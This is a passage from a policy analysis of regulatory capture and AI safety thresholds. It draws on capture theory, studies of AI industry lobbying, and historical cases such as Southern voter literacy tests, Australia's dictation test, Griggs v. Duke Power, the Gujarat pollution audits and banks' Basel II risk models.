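A self-interested company often has allies who sincerely want the same rule. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists". The Independent Institute explains that Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they believed drinking was evil, while the bans increased bootleggers' income. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) gives a thirteenth-century example of the self-interested side, London's weavers, who obtained protection for their trade through a provision of Magna Carta on cloth. Yandle concluded that industry and labour want protection from competition, technological change and losses (quoted in Cafe Hayek, *Quotation of the Day 5093*, 2025). A carefully written rule can give them this protection while appearing to serve only the public.

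Yandle's theory predicts a threshold with a real safety argument behind it and details that suit a company. Campaigners may care mainly that the rule is strict, and leave the choice of proxy or the exemptions to people with more technical knowledge. One way to check for an alliance between campaigners and a company is to propose a version of the rule that keeps the safety benefit but removes the company's advantage, for instance by paying for smaller developers' tests. If the company then withdraws its support, the advantage probably mattered to it.

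Officials can also adopt an industry's point of view without any pressure or reward. James Kwak calls this cultural capture in his chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (edited by Carpenter and Moss, 2014). People who deal with an industry every day may come to share its assumptions and vocabulary without noticing. Kwak's theory predicts that officials will copy the industry's own measure and cutoff because they can't easily imagine another. Carpenter and Moss expect cultural capture to weaken rules more often than it creates barriers to entry, because all firms can agree to argue for lower costs, whereas a barrier helps some firms and hurts others. Cultural capture is very hard to prove, since an official persuaded by good arguments from the industry would behave the same way.

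### What counts as proof

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that regulated railroads. He wrote that the new regulator "is, or can be made, of great use to the railroads". Scholars have long quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected. A leaked email in which an AI lobbyist boasts of influence would be weak evidence for the same reason.

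Under their definition of regulatory capture, the industry has to steer regulation its own way consistently or repeatedly, and has to do so intentionally. To prove capture, a critic has to do three things:

1. State what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

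This is much stricter than Stigler's method of inferring a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They think the best-documented American case is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which, according to Stigler, had not allowed a single new major airline since 1938. Even there, they consider proof of industry action elusive.

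Under this standard, capture has to be consistent or repeated, so one convenient AI threshold isn't enough to establish it. A company that writes a lenient threshold into its own safety policy has a conflict of interest, but it hasn't captured a regulator unless it also steered the law that lets it set its own threshold.

The table turns the standard into a checklist for a disputed threshold.

| Question | Evidence that would help | Evidence that is too weak |
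|---|---|---|
| What should the threshold achieve? | An estimate of which dangerous models each possible cutoff would catch | A general appeal to safety or innovation |
| What would officials have chosen without the company? | Dated drafts, or independent advice from before the company intervened | A critic's guess after the event |
| Did the threshold move towards the company's interest and away from its purpose? | A list of the models and firms that each version covers | The final version suits the company |
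| Did the company intend this? | Internal test results or cost estimates that predate its proposal | The company had a motive |
| What did the company do? | Its proposed wording, submissions and records of meetings | Officials met the company, but nobody knows what they discussed |
| Did the company's action cause the change? | Officials' reasons, and a check for new evidence or requests from other groups | The change came after the lobbying |
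| How much did the change harm the public? | A comparison with the better threshold and with no threshold at all | The threshold is imperfect |

The rising American limits on computer exports would fail this test, even though they benefited computer makers, because faster foreign machines explain the increases. The truck limits in Texas and Louisiana do much better. They obviously benefited the railroads and had no apparent public purpose, and Stigler considered it incontrovertible that the railroads had a part in making them.

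### Weak and strong capture

The checklist's last question matters because capture varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if special interests have made a regulation less useful but the public is still better off with it than without it. They call it strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new one.

Suppose a well-placed threshold would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year and cost $100 million to comply with, for a net benefit of $400 million. Companies persuade the legislature to raise it, so that it prevents $250 million of harm and costs $80 million. The net benefit falls to $170 million. This is weak capture, because abolishing the rule would still make the public worse off. If the companies instead won an exemption for nearly every dangerous model, the rule might prevent only $10 million of harm while still costing $80 million.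 This would be strong capture, because the public would be better off without the rule.

The distinction between strong and weak capture depends on a rule's results, not the motives behind it. Carpenter and Moss accept that even a rule written entirely to serve an industry is only weakly captured if the public still gains from it. In the book's conclusion, they suspect that strong capture is far less common than weak capture. So proof that a company influenced an AI threshold would usually be a reason to correct the threshold, and only rarely a reason to repeal the law.

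Repeal can also be what the industry wants. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which companies get a rule weakened or left unenforced. They contrast it with Stigler's concern that incumbents use rules to keep competitors out. They say most of the recent discussion of capture has been about the corrosive kind. When corrosive capture is strong, the remedy may be to replace the rules with better ones rather than repeal them.

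### What two studies of AI policy measured

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts how the industry influences American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

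Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academic research in 10 and control of information in nine. Influence through the media came up in seven, as did the status of technology executives and experts, which is one of Kwak's forms of cultural capture.

Several comments apply directly to thresholds. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have more data than their critics. The same person suggested that a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that it avoids new spending while its competitors have to catch up. Other experts worried that companies' voluntary safety policies were setting the agenda for regulation. California, New York and Illinois have since built their laws around such policies, although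 legislators might have chosen that approach anyway.

Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured. The majority feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three doubted that companies were trying to do this, because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. That argument is out of date now that several developers have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

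The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but they agreed much less on the rest. Proving capture requires stating what the public interest is, and this disagreement shows how hard that is. The sample was small and not random, and the table of channels may have prompted some of the answers. The counts show how many interviews raised a channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works.

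In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 "capture mechanisms", including lobbying, the movement of staff between government and industry, and standard-setting by groups of companies. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

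The results depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and the movement of staff between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%. The categories also left a lot of room for judgement. Two people read each article independently, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. The final figures reflect what they agreed on after discussing their differences.

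Many of the instances have little to do with thresholds. The most common category outside public debate was evading existing law, such as antitrust, privacy and copyright rules. Birhane and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency, but they acknowledge that their results do not show whether these mechanisms changed regulatory outcomes.

Neither study can show how far a company moved a particular cutoff, because one counts interviews and the other counts articles. To measure that, researchers would have to collect the successive drafts of a threshold, record what each company and campaign group requested and when, and list the models that each draft covered. They would also need an estimate of what officials would have chosen otherwise, perhaps from a similar jurisdiction where companies lobbied less. Wei and colleagues report one expert's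 reference to industry attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act, but this doesn't establish that the attempts had an effect.

### Expertise and opposite accusations

Regulators do need what companies know, and Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives officials technical expertise. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer.

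Testimony can be both expert and self-serving. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress both useful information and points that suited the company. Policymakers don't have to reject such evidence because it serves the company. It matters more whether someone without a stake can check it, and whether policymakers know which products the proposed threshold would cover.

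Another objection is that people blame capture for both strict and lax rules. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from AI may expose the public to capture by big technology companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also opposes a central AI regulator, but notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It gives more weight to pressure from groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as teachers, lawyers and health-care providers. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared rules that were too weak.

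Capture can make a threshold too strict or too lax, but the two accusations require different evidence. A critic who alleges capture has to show that a strict threshold burdens competitors more than safety requires, or that a lax one misses dangerous models it should cover. A critic who would call either result capture hasn't explained anything, and can avoid this by saying in advance which cutoff would serve the public.

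Accusations of regulatory capture can themselves serve private interests. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies that complain about capture are sincere. They also cite Adler's 2021 study of Boston's ride-for-hire industry, where talk of capture helped to legitimise deregulation.

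## What went wrong when interested officials ran eligibility tests?

The voter literacy tests of the American South are unusually good evidence of what interested officials can do with a test they control. Regulatory capture is often hard to prove because people who bend a rule rarely explain their intent. But the white politicians who wrote Mississippi's voting rules in 1890 explained theirs in speeches that newspapers printed, and some seventy years later federal investigators read the forms that county officials had marked.

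### Mississippi's "understanding" clause

The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which took effect in 1870, forbids states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Mississippi's population was almost 58% Black in 1890, when the state held a convention to write a new constitution. White Democrats had held power there since 1875 through violence and fraud. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Voting in Mississippi* (1965) recounts that the convention had 133 white delegates and one Black delegate, and that its declared purpose was white supremacy. Because of the amendment, the delegates needed rules that did not mention race.

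Section 244 of Mississippi's 1890 constitution required a voter to be able to read any section of the state constitution, understand it when someone read it aloud, or give a reasonable interpretation of it.

A reading test alone would have excluded a much larger share of Black voters than white voters. *Answers to Interrogatories of State of Mississippi*, a U.S. government filing in its later lawsuit against the state, quotes a delegate who put illiteracy at 11% among white people and 76% among Black people. Supporters said the other two options were "designed to furnish a loophole to qualify illiterate whites", in a phrase recorded by the historian Albert Kirwan.

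Judge Chrisman, another delegate, predicted that a registrar who wanted a man to vote would read him the ban on slavery and ask if he understood it, while one who didn't would make him explain the ban on ex post facto laws, which punish acts committed before the law existed. The convention adopted the clause anyway. The state's governor thought it would do no great harm, though he said "much depends upon the way in which it is administered".

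The table shows the share of voting-age people who were registered to vote in Mississippi. The figures up to 1964 come from the Commission's 1965 report, and those for 1967 come from its report *Political Participation* (1968). The figures for years before 1955 cover only men.

| Year | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| 1867 | 66.9% | 55.0% |
| 1892 | 5.7% | 56.5% |
| 1899 | 9.1% | 81.5% |
| 1955 | 4.3% | 59.6% |
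| 1964 | 6.7% | over 70% |
| 1967 | 59.8% | 91.5% |

The test was only one cause of the collapse. Armed men had been keeping Black voters away since 1875, and the new constitution also introduced a $2 poll tax and long residence requirements. From the early 1900s, the Democratic Party barred Black voters from its primaries, which in practice decided most elections. Even people who wanted this result disagreed about its cause. In 1902, a member of the committee that drafted the voting rules gave most of the credit to the poll tax, while in 1946 Senator Theodore Bilbo credited section 244.

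The trend in literacy is better evidence about the test itself. According to the U.S. government, illiteracy among Black Mississippians of voting age fell from about 53% in 1899 to less than 9% in 1952. Many more of them would have passed a fairly run reading test, but the share registered to vote halved. The comparison isn't perfect, because the closed primaries and fear of reprisals gave people good reason not to apply, but it is hard to believe that officials were measuring literacy.

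### Exemptions for people already inside

In 1898, Louisiana set demanding requirements for voter registration but protected white voters by exempting anyone who had been entitled to vote before 1 January 1867, along with that person's sons and grandsons. Black men could not vote in Louisiana until 1868, so this "grandfather clause" exempted almost only white families.

The designers of Louisiana's educational test for voters had a good idea of who would pass it. According to an account quoted in *The Louisiana Story*, the test had to be high enough to bar Black voters "effectively", and probably no more than 10% of Black adults could pass it. A developer that proposes a cutoff after testing its own model in private has the same advantage.

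Until December 1908, a man with a qualifying ancestor could register in North Carolina without taking the literacy test, and he then kept the vote for life. Anyone who registered later had to pass the test. Oklahoma had a similar clause, and *Literacy Test* notes that because of it, only Black applicants had to take the state's test. The Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's clause in *Guinn v. United States* (1915).

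Louisiana then gave up its own grandfather clause and in 1921 adopted a test much like Mississippi's, in which applicants had to interpret a section of the state or federal constitution. The state's leaders had rejected that method in 1898. The governor then called the grandfather clause "more upright and manly" than leaving the decision to officials' discretion, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Louisiana v. United States* (1965).

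An exemption can have the same effect without mentioning anyone's ancestors. In 1954 Mississippi amended section 244 to require applicants to read *and* interpret a section, and to show an understanding of the duties of citizenship. The amendment excused everyone who had registered before 1 January 1954. According to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, that covered about two-thirds of white adults and one-twentieth of eligible Black adults. Supporters said openly that the amendment's purpose was to limit Black registration. On its own, the exemption looks like an ordinary transitional provision.

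### How registrars used their discretion

By the early 1960s, an applicant for voter registration in Mississippi had to copy out a section of the state constitution, explain it in writing and describe the duties of a citizen. The county registrar chose the section and marked the answers, and state law gave no standard for doing either.

The Commission examined the forms from Issaquena County, a farming area of 2,700 people, 68% of them Black. In October 1964, every white adult in the county was registered to vote and no Black adult was. Between July 1961 and February 1965, white applicants filled in about 150 forms, and all passed on their first attempt. Ninety Black applicants filled in 128 forms. Nine of these applicants passed, most after several attempts and all after federal investigators had arrived.

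The choice of question accounts for part of the gap. In the two years before the first Black applicant appeared, 107 of 133 white applicants received one of three short sections, such as "All elections by the people shall be by ballot." After that, nearly half the Black applicants received very difficult sections. One of these, Section 182, which no white applicant received, is a single long sentence about when the legislature may exempt corporations from tax.

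Officials widened the gap when they marked the tests. The examples below come from the Commission and from *United States of America v. State of Louisiana* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 1963).

| Applicant | Section to interpret | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, Mississippi | Voters in each district elect senators every four years | "equible wrights" | Passed |
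| White, Louisiana | Article 1, section 3 of the state constitution | "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" | Passed |
| Black, Louisiana | The right to assemble peaceably | A person may join any group he chooses, within the law | Failed |
| Black, Louisiana | A tax on rolling stock whose owners live outside the state | If the owner lives outside the state, the tax may not exceed forty mills on the dollar | Failed |

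White applicants also had help. In Issaquena, 15 of the 48 who interpreted the section on senators gave nearly the same sentence, about people "who keep abreast of the times". In Louisiana, one white applicant signed the registrar's sample answer card by mistake.

The Commission picked counties where few Black applicants had succeeded, so Issaquena can't be treated as representative of the whole state. But records from 31 Mississippi counties showed that registrars in at least two-thirds of them had given Black applicants harder sections than white applicants.

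The tests' content would have been hard to justify even if officials had marked them honestly. Georgia offered some applicants a test in which they had to answer 20 of 30 questions correctly. One question was how the state constitution provides for changing a "county site", the town where a county has its government. The Louisiana court saw no connection between being an informed voter and interpreting any constitutional section a registrar might pick. It noted that the state had 37,365 illiterate people on its rolls in 1962, and that the test let a registrar fail eight Black schoolteachers while passing eight illiterate white people.

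A rejected applicant had little chance of redress. Most Louisiana registrars gave the test orally, which left no written answers for a court to review. In 1960 Mississippi authorised registrars to destroy their records. In 1962 it told them not to give most rejected applicants a reason, because giving one would count as illegal help with the next attempt.

### From a fair text to a fair test

These laws survived for decades partly because judges looked at their wording. In *Lassiter v. Northampton County Board of Elections* (1959), a Black citizen of North Carolina challenged a rule that voters must be able to read and write any section of the state constitution. She had refused to take the test, so the judges had no graded test to examine. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule, reasoning that it applied to everyone and that literacy is race-neutral and has some relation to intelligent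 voting.

The Court left room for later challenges. It said that officials might discriminate by using a test that was fair on its face, but that nobody had alleged this in Lassiter's case. It also noted that people who had registered under the old grandfather clause might still be voting without having taken the test, but it did not decide that issue because the state case had not raised it.

In *Louisiana v. United States*, the Court struck down the state's interpretation test for voters, both as written and as applied, calling it "not a test, but a trap". The state conceded that its law gave registrars discretion and "no definite and objective standards". The evidence of how officials used the test came from at least 21 parishes (Louisiana's counties) where registrars had begun to apply it in the 1950s. Between 1956 and 1960, Black registration in those parishes fell from 25,361 to 10,256,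 while white registration rose slightly. Some of that fall came from purges, in which segregationist groups challenged the registrations of thousands of Black voters.

Louisiana had meanwhile written a more objective test. Applicants drew one of ten cards and had to answer four of its six multiple-choice questions correctly. The Court barred the 21 parishes from using the new test on people whom the old one could have kept out, unless every existing voter registered again. It did not rule on whether the new test was lawful.

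Replacing a biased test with a fair one preserves some of the earlier bias if only newcomers have to take it. Suppose a parish has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black adults, and biased marking has put 900 of the white adults and 100 of the Black adults on the rolls. The parish then adopts a fair test, which half of the test-takers in each group pass. If only the unregistered adults take it, the rolls end up with 950 white and 550 Black voters, which leaves half the original gap. If everyone takes it, the rolls end up with 500 of each.

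### Suspending the tests and approving changes in advance

Lawsuits were too slow to keep up with the states. On 10 April 1962 a federal appeals court ordered the registrar of Forrest County, Mississippi, to help Black applicants as he had helped white ones, and to ignore trivial errors. One week later, Mississippi legislators introduced bills requiring every applicant to complete the form perfectly and without help, and the bills became law in May. In the Alabama county that includes Selma, four years of litigation raised Black registration from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 Black adults. A broader federal challenge to Mississippi's voting laws failed in a lower court in 1964 without a trial, and the Supreme Court revived it only in March 1965.

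Congress responded with the Voting Rights Act of August 1965, which set its own threshold. The Act covered any state or county that had a voting test in November 1964 and where fewer than half of voting-age residents were registered or fewer than half voted in that month's presidential election. This was an imperfect proxy for discrimination. It covered Alaska, for example, and missed places that kept Black people from voting without using a test.

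Section 4 of the act suspended literacy, knowledge and "good moral character" tests in the covered areas for at least five years. Section 5 barred a covered state from applying any new voting rule until it had either won a ruling from a federal court in Washington or submitted the rule to the US attorney general and received no objection within 60 days. In court, the burden of proof now fell on the state instead of the rejected applicant, and the state had to show that the rule had neither the purpose nor the effect of denying the vote because of race.

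South Carolina sued and lost in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966). In the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, the Supreme Court held that Congress could use any rational means to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment. It found the burden of proof bearable because the states knew best how their own officials had behaved. Justice Hugo Black, who had written the Louisiana opinion a year earlier, agreed that Congress could suspend the tests but objected to making states get federal approval before changing their voting laws. He thought this treated them as "little more than conquered provinces". The approval requirement, Section 5, did cover harmless changes, and South Carolina needed permission to keep its polling places open until seven in the evening instead of six.

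Black voter registration in Mississippi rose from 6.7% in 1964 to 59.8% in 1967. Suspending the tests doesn't explain the whole increase, since the Voting Rights Act also sent federal examiners to register people directly and civil rights groups were running registration drives. But registration rose so quickly that apathy or illiteracy is very unlikely to have been the main obstacle.

The formula eventually went out of date. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could no longer use it to decide which places needed advance approval, because it used no registration or turnout data from after the early 1970s. Congress failed to replace the formula in the following decade (Dinan, *South Carolina v. Katzenbach*), so Section 5 remained law but applied almost nowhere.

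### Australia's dictation test

Southern registrars controlled both the questions and the marking, but Australian immigration officers needed to control only the language of the test. Under the Immigration Restriction Act 1901, an officer could ask a new arrival to write out a 50-word passage dictated in a European language of the officer's choice, and could exclude anyone who failed. A Chinese merchant who wrote excellent English might be tested in Swedish, and the officer could then fail the merchant while marking the test accurately.

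Officers also decided who took the test, and they did not normally give it to white British arrivals. According to the National Museum of Australia, officers gave the test 1,359 times before 1909, but only 52 people passed, and nobody passed after that.

The test was part of the White Australia policy, but the act did not limit it to that use. In 1934 the government wanted to keep out Egon Kisch, a Czech journalist and communist who had come to speak against fascism and war. Kisch knew several European languages, so the authorities tested him in Scottish Gaelic. He failed, and a court sentenced him to six months in prison. The High Court of Australia overturned the conviction because it did not consider Scottish Gaelic a "European language" under the act.

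Kisch stayed long enough to address large crowds, but the ruling still let officers choose a language the applicant didn't know, provided it was a more widely spoken one. Parliament didn't abolish the test until 1958. Officials will also use such a flexible test for purposes its drafters didn't have in mind, as the government did when it turned the test against Kisch, a white political opponent.

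### Duke Power's aptitude tests

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a test that was marked honestly and adopted without proven bad intent. Until 1965, Black employees at a Duke Power plant in North Carolina could work only in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On the day a federal ban on job discrimination took effect, the company began requiring new employees in the other departments to pass two standard aptitude tests. They also needed a high school diploma.

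The company set the pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so roughly half of graduates would have failed. At the time, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Nobody had studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted good work at the plant. White employees hired under the older rules, without a diploma or a test score, were still doing their jobs well and winning promotions, which suggested that the new requirements didn't matter much.

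The Court accepted that the company might have meant no harm, but ruled for the Black employees. An employer whose test excludes one race far more than another must show that the test relates to the job. Applicants therefore don't have to prove what managers were thinking.

*Griggs* also shows how an exemption can help test a threshold. If people exempt from a threshold do as well as people who had to meet it, the threshold probably measures the wrong thing. An employer can check this by comparing test scores with later performance. This method works poorly for catastrophic risk from AI because the data on outcomes would come from the catastrophes regulators want to prevent.

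### Britain's Work Capability Assessment

Britain introduced the Work Capability Assessment in 2008 to decide which sick and disabled people could receive a benefit without having to look for work. It gives points for specific limitations, such as being unable to cover a certain distance without stopping, and 15 points are normally enough to qualify. A contractor's health professional assesses the claimant and makes a recommendation, and a government official decides. The assessment's content is far more relevant to its purpose than a clause on corporate tax is to voting. Rejected claimants can also appeal to an independent tribunal.

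The contractor, Atos Healthcare, had its own incentives. In 2013 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the government had paid Atos £112.4 million in 2011–12 for 738,000 assessments. A company in this position gains by working quickly and cheaply, while the public pays for the tribunals that correct its mistakes.

Some critics alleged that assessors had targets to meet. In 2012 the Channel 4 programme *Dispatches* secretly filmed a training session in which a doctor was told that assessors who put more than about 12 or 13% of people in the most protected group would have their work checked. The government and Atos denied that there were targets. Auditing unusual results can be a sensible check on quality, but assessors who want to avoid an audit will learn to keep their results near the average.

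The Public Accounts Committee found that claimants won 38% of appeals. By early 2018 the figure was about 70%. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 70% of all refusals were wrong. Since 2013 claimants had also had to go through an internal review before appealing, which changed the mix of cases that reached a tribunal. Some claimants won because they gave new evidence in person. Even so, the appeals gave the public an error rate to argue about, which Louisiana's applicants never had.

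Appeals don't correct errors in a claimant's favor, because a claimant who wrongly receives a benefit won't appeal. An appeal system for AI developers would have the same problem unless outsiders could challenge a finding that a model is safe.

### Which safeguards were missing

| Test | What the tester controlled | Relevance of the content | Who avoided the test | How to contest a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
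| Mississippi, after 1954 | Section, help and marking | Very little | Everyone already on the rolls | Try again, usually without a reason for the rejection |
| Louisiana, interpretation test | Whether to give it, section and marking | Very little | Existing voters, unless someone challenged them | No effective remedy in the state |
| Australia | Whether to give it, and the language | None, if the applicant would never use the language | Most white British arrivals | Courts, on narrow grounds |
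| Duke Power | Choice of tests and pass marks | Unproven | Staff already in the better departments | Discrimination lawsuit |
| Work Capability Assessment | Judgement of each limitation | Direct, though people dispute the details | No comparable insiders | Independent tribunal |

Two more Mississippi counties suggest that removing one kind of discretion is not enough. In Humphreys County, the registrar said he used the constitution's 286 sections strictly in order, and his records supported this. But he still marked the tests, and some sections were nearly impossible for anyone to interpret. None of the 16 Black applicants who tried between August 1964 and February 1965 passed. The registrar had never had to take the test, and when a member of the Commission asked him to interpret section 182, he first read the wrong section and then declined to answer.

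In Washington County, applicants drew a slip from a box that held only relatively easy sections, and Black witnesses thought the registrar marked fairly. About 12% of Black adults there were registered, a much higher share than in neighbouring counties. The fairer test was only part of the reason, since a local registration group had been active since 1943. Fair marking couldn't undo the effects of segregated schools, which had left the county's Black residents with a median of five years' schooling and its white residents with twelve.

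### Where the analogy with AI fails

The Southern tests took a basic right from people the state had already stripped of power, and the tests were backed by violence. In 1955 a gunman in Humphreys County, Mississippi, killed a Black man who led a voter registration drive. A company that has to write a safety report because of a badly drawn threshold suffers nothing comparable. It also has lawyers, money and access to legislators, while a Black Mississippian could not vote out the people who wrote the test.

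Registrars also wanted other people to fail, whereas an AI developer usually wants its own model to stay below a danger threshold. The closer parallel is therefore how registrars treated white applicants. They asked them easy questions, helped them, and accepted answers such as "equible wrights". The exclusionary side of the tests resembles AI policy only when a company seeks a threshold that burdens its rivals, or an exemption for products already on the market.

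Bias will also be harder to detect in AI testing than it was in voter registration. A rejected voter could complain to federal investigators, but people endangered by a model may not know they are at risk. Investigators in Issaquena could compare about 150 forms from white applicants with 128 from Black applicants who had faced the same registrar. A frontier developer may test only a few major models a year, each different from the last, and rarely tests a competitor's model under the same conditions. Critics also can't expect an AI company to state a bad purpose openly, as the delegates of 1890 did in their speeches.

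Congress could suspend literacy tests because letting illiterate people vote endangered nobody. Suspending tests for dangerous AI capabilities would leave the danger in place and remove a way of detecting it. Of the Voting Rights Act's two main remedies, suspending tests and requiring advance approval of changes, only the second has an obvious use for AI thresholds.

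## What happens when regulated firms supply their own measurements?

A company that tests its own product usually wants it to pass. Outsiders can rarely tell how much this affects the result, because the company's figure is the only one they have. In a few industries, economists have obtained a second figure for comparison. In India, they sent engineers to re-measure pollution that factories' own auditors had reported. In banking, they compared banks' forecasts with later losses, or with other banks' forecasts for the same loan.

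### How factories in Gujarat bought clean audits

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat began to require yearly environmental audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules bar an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the firm can lose its licence if its reports prove inaccurate.

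*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found signs that auditors often skipped the pollution measurements. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Factories could shop around for a lenient auditor, and an auditor who didn't measure could offer the lowest price.

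The auditors' readings clustered just under the legal limits. The limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, and 7% above it. Independent engineers who measured the same chimneys found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

The engineers' readings showed that real emissions did not cluster just under the limit. This rules out two explanations, other than cheating, for the cluster in the auditors' reports: that factories cleaned up just enough to comply, or that industry persuaded the regulator to set the limit where most plants already were. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. They also reported fewer very low readings than the engineers did, probably because inventing a reading just under the limit cost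 less than documenting a very low one.

### Changing who hires and pays the auditor

The researchers and the regulator then ran an experiment with all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, 233 plants chosen at random worked under new rules, while the other 240 kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
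2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of measuring.
3. Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

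False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from roughly 29% of readings to 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported fewer passes at plants under the new rules than at plants that still hired them directly. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' back-checks.

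Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at comparison plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

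The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limits. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by more than ten times, but in under 10% of cases when the excess was less than half the limit. Plants therefore responded to the level that brought serious punishment, which was far above the legal limit. More honest testing of AI models might have just as little effect near a threshold if regulators act only on extreme results.

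Because the researchers chose the plants at random, they could show that the new rules as a package caused these improvements, but not how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new rules. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could take the higher fee without reporting accurately if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if auditors weren't assigned at random.

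The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might have begun colluding with the auditors if it had run longer. The researchers estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

Developers will also choose and pay their own auditors under Illinois's frontier AI law. Gujarat's record suggests that the law's bans on conflicts of interest may achieve little if a developer can quietly hire a more lenient auditor next time.

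### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. An international agreement of 1988, Basel I, required the same share of capital for every ordinary company loan, however risky. Under its successor, Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could instead use its own model to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A formula turns that estimate into a risk weight, and the basic requirement is:

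capital = 8% × risk weight × loan

Suppose a bank lends a company €100 million without security and reports a 0.38% chance of default. The risk weight is 65%, so the bank needs about €5.2 million of capital. If it had reported 0.54%, the risk weight would have been 76% and the bank would have needed about €6.1 million. Nobody could tell from one loan which estimate was right, but the lower one reduces the capital the bank needs by about €900,000.

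*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested banks' own estimates of the chance of default, using records of German loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the new rules. Supervisors approved those banks' models one group of loans at a time, so for several years each bank had some loans under the new rules and others under the old ones. The bank estimated the chance of default for both, but the estimate affected how much capital it needed only under the new rules.

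This allowed the researchers to compare two banks' estimates for the same company in the same year, when only one of the estimates affected capital requirements. That estimate was 22 to 29% lower. Banks also underestimated defaults under the new rules. They predicted that 1.8% of loans would default in a year on average, and between 2.1 and 3.0% did. Under the old rules they predicted 2.6%, and between 1.9 and 2.6% did.

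The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a bank saves most by understating estimates that are already low. Those estimates were the least accurate. The table divides the loans under the new rules into four equal groups.

| Reported chance of default | Actual defaults compared with the average estimate | Capital required per €100 of unsecured lending | Capital required if estimates had matched defaults |
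|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
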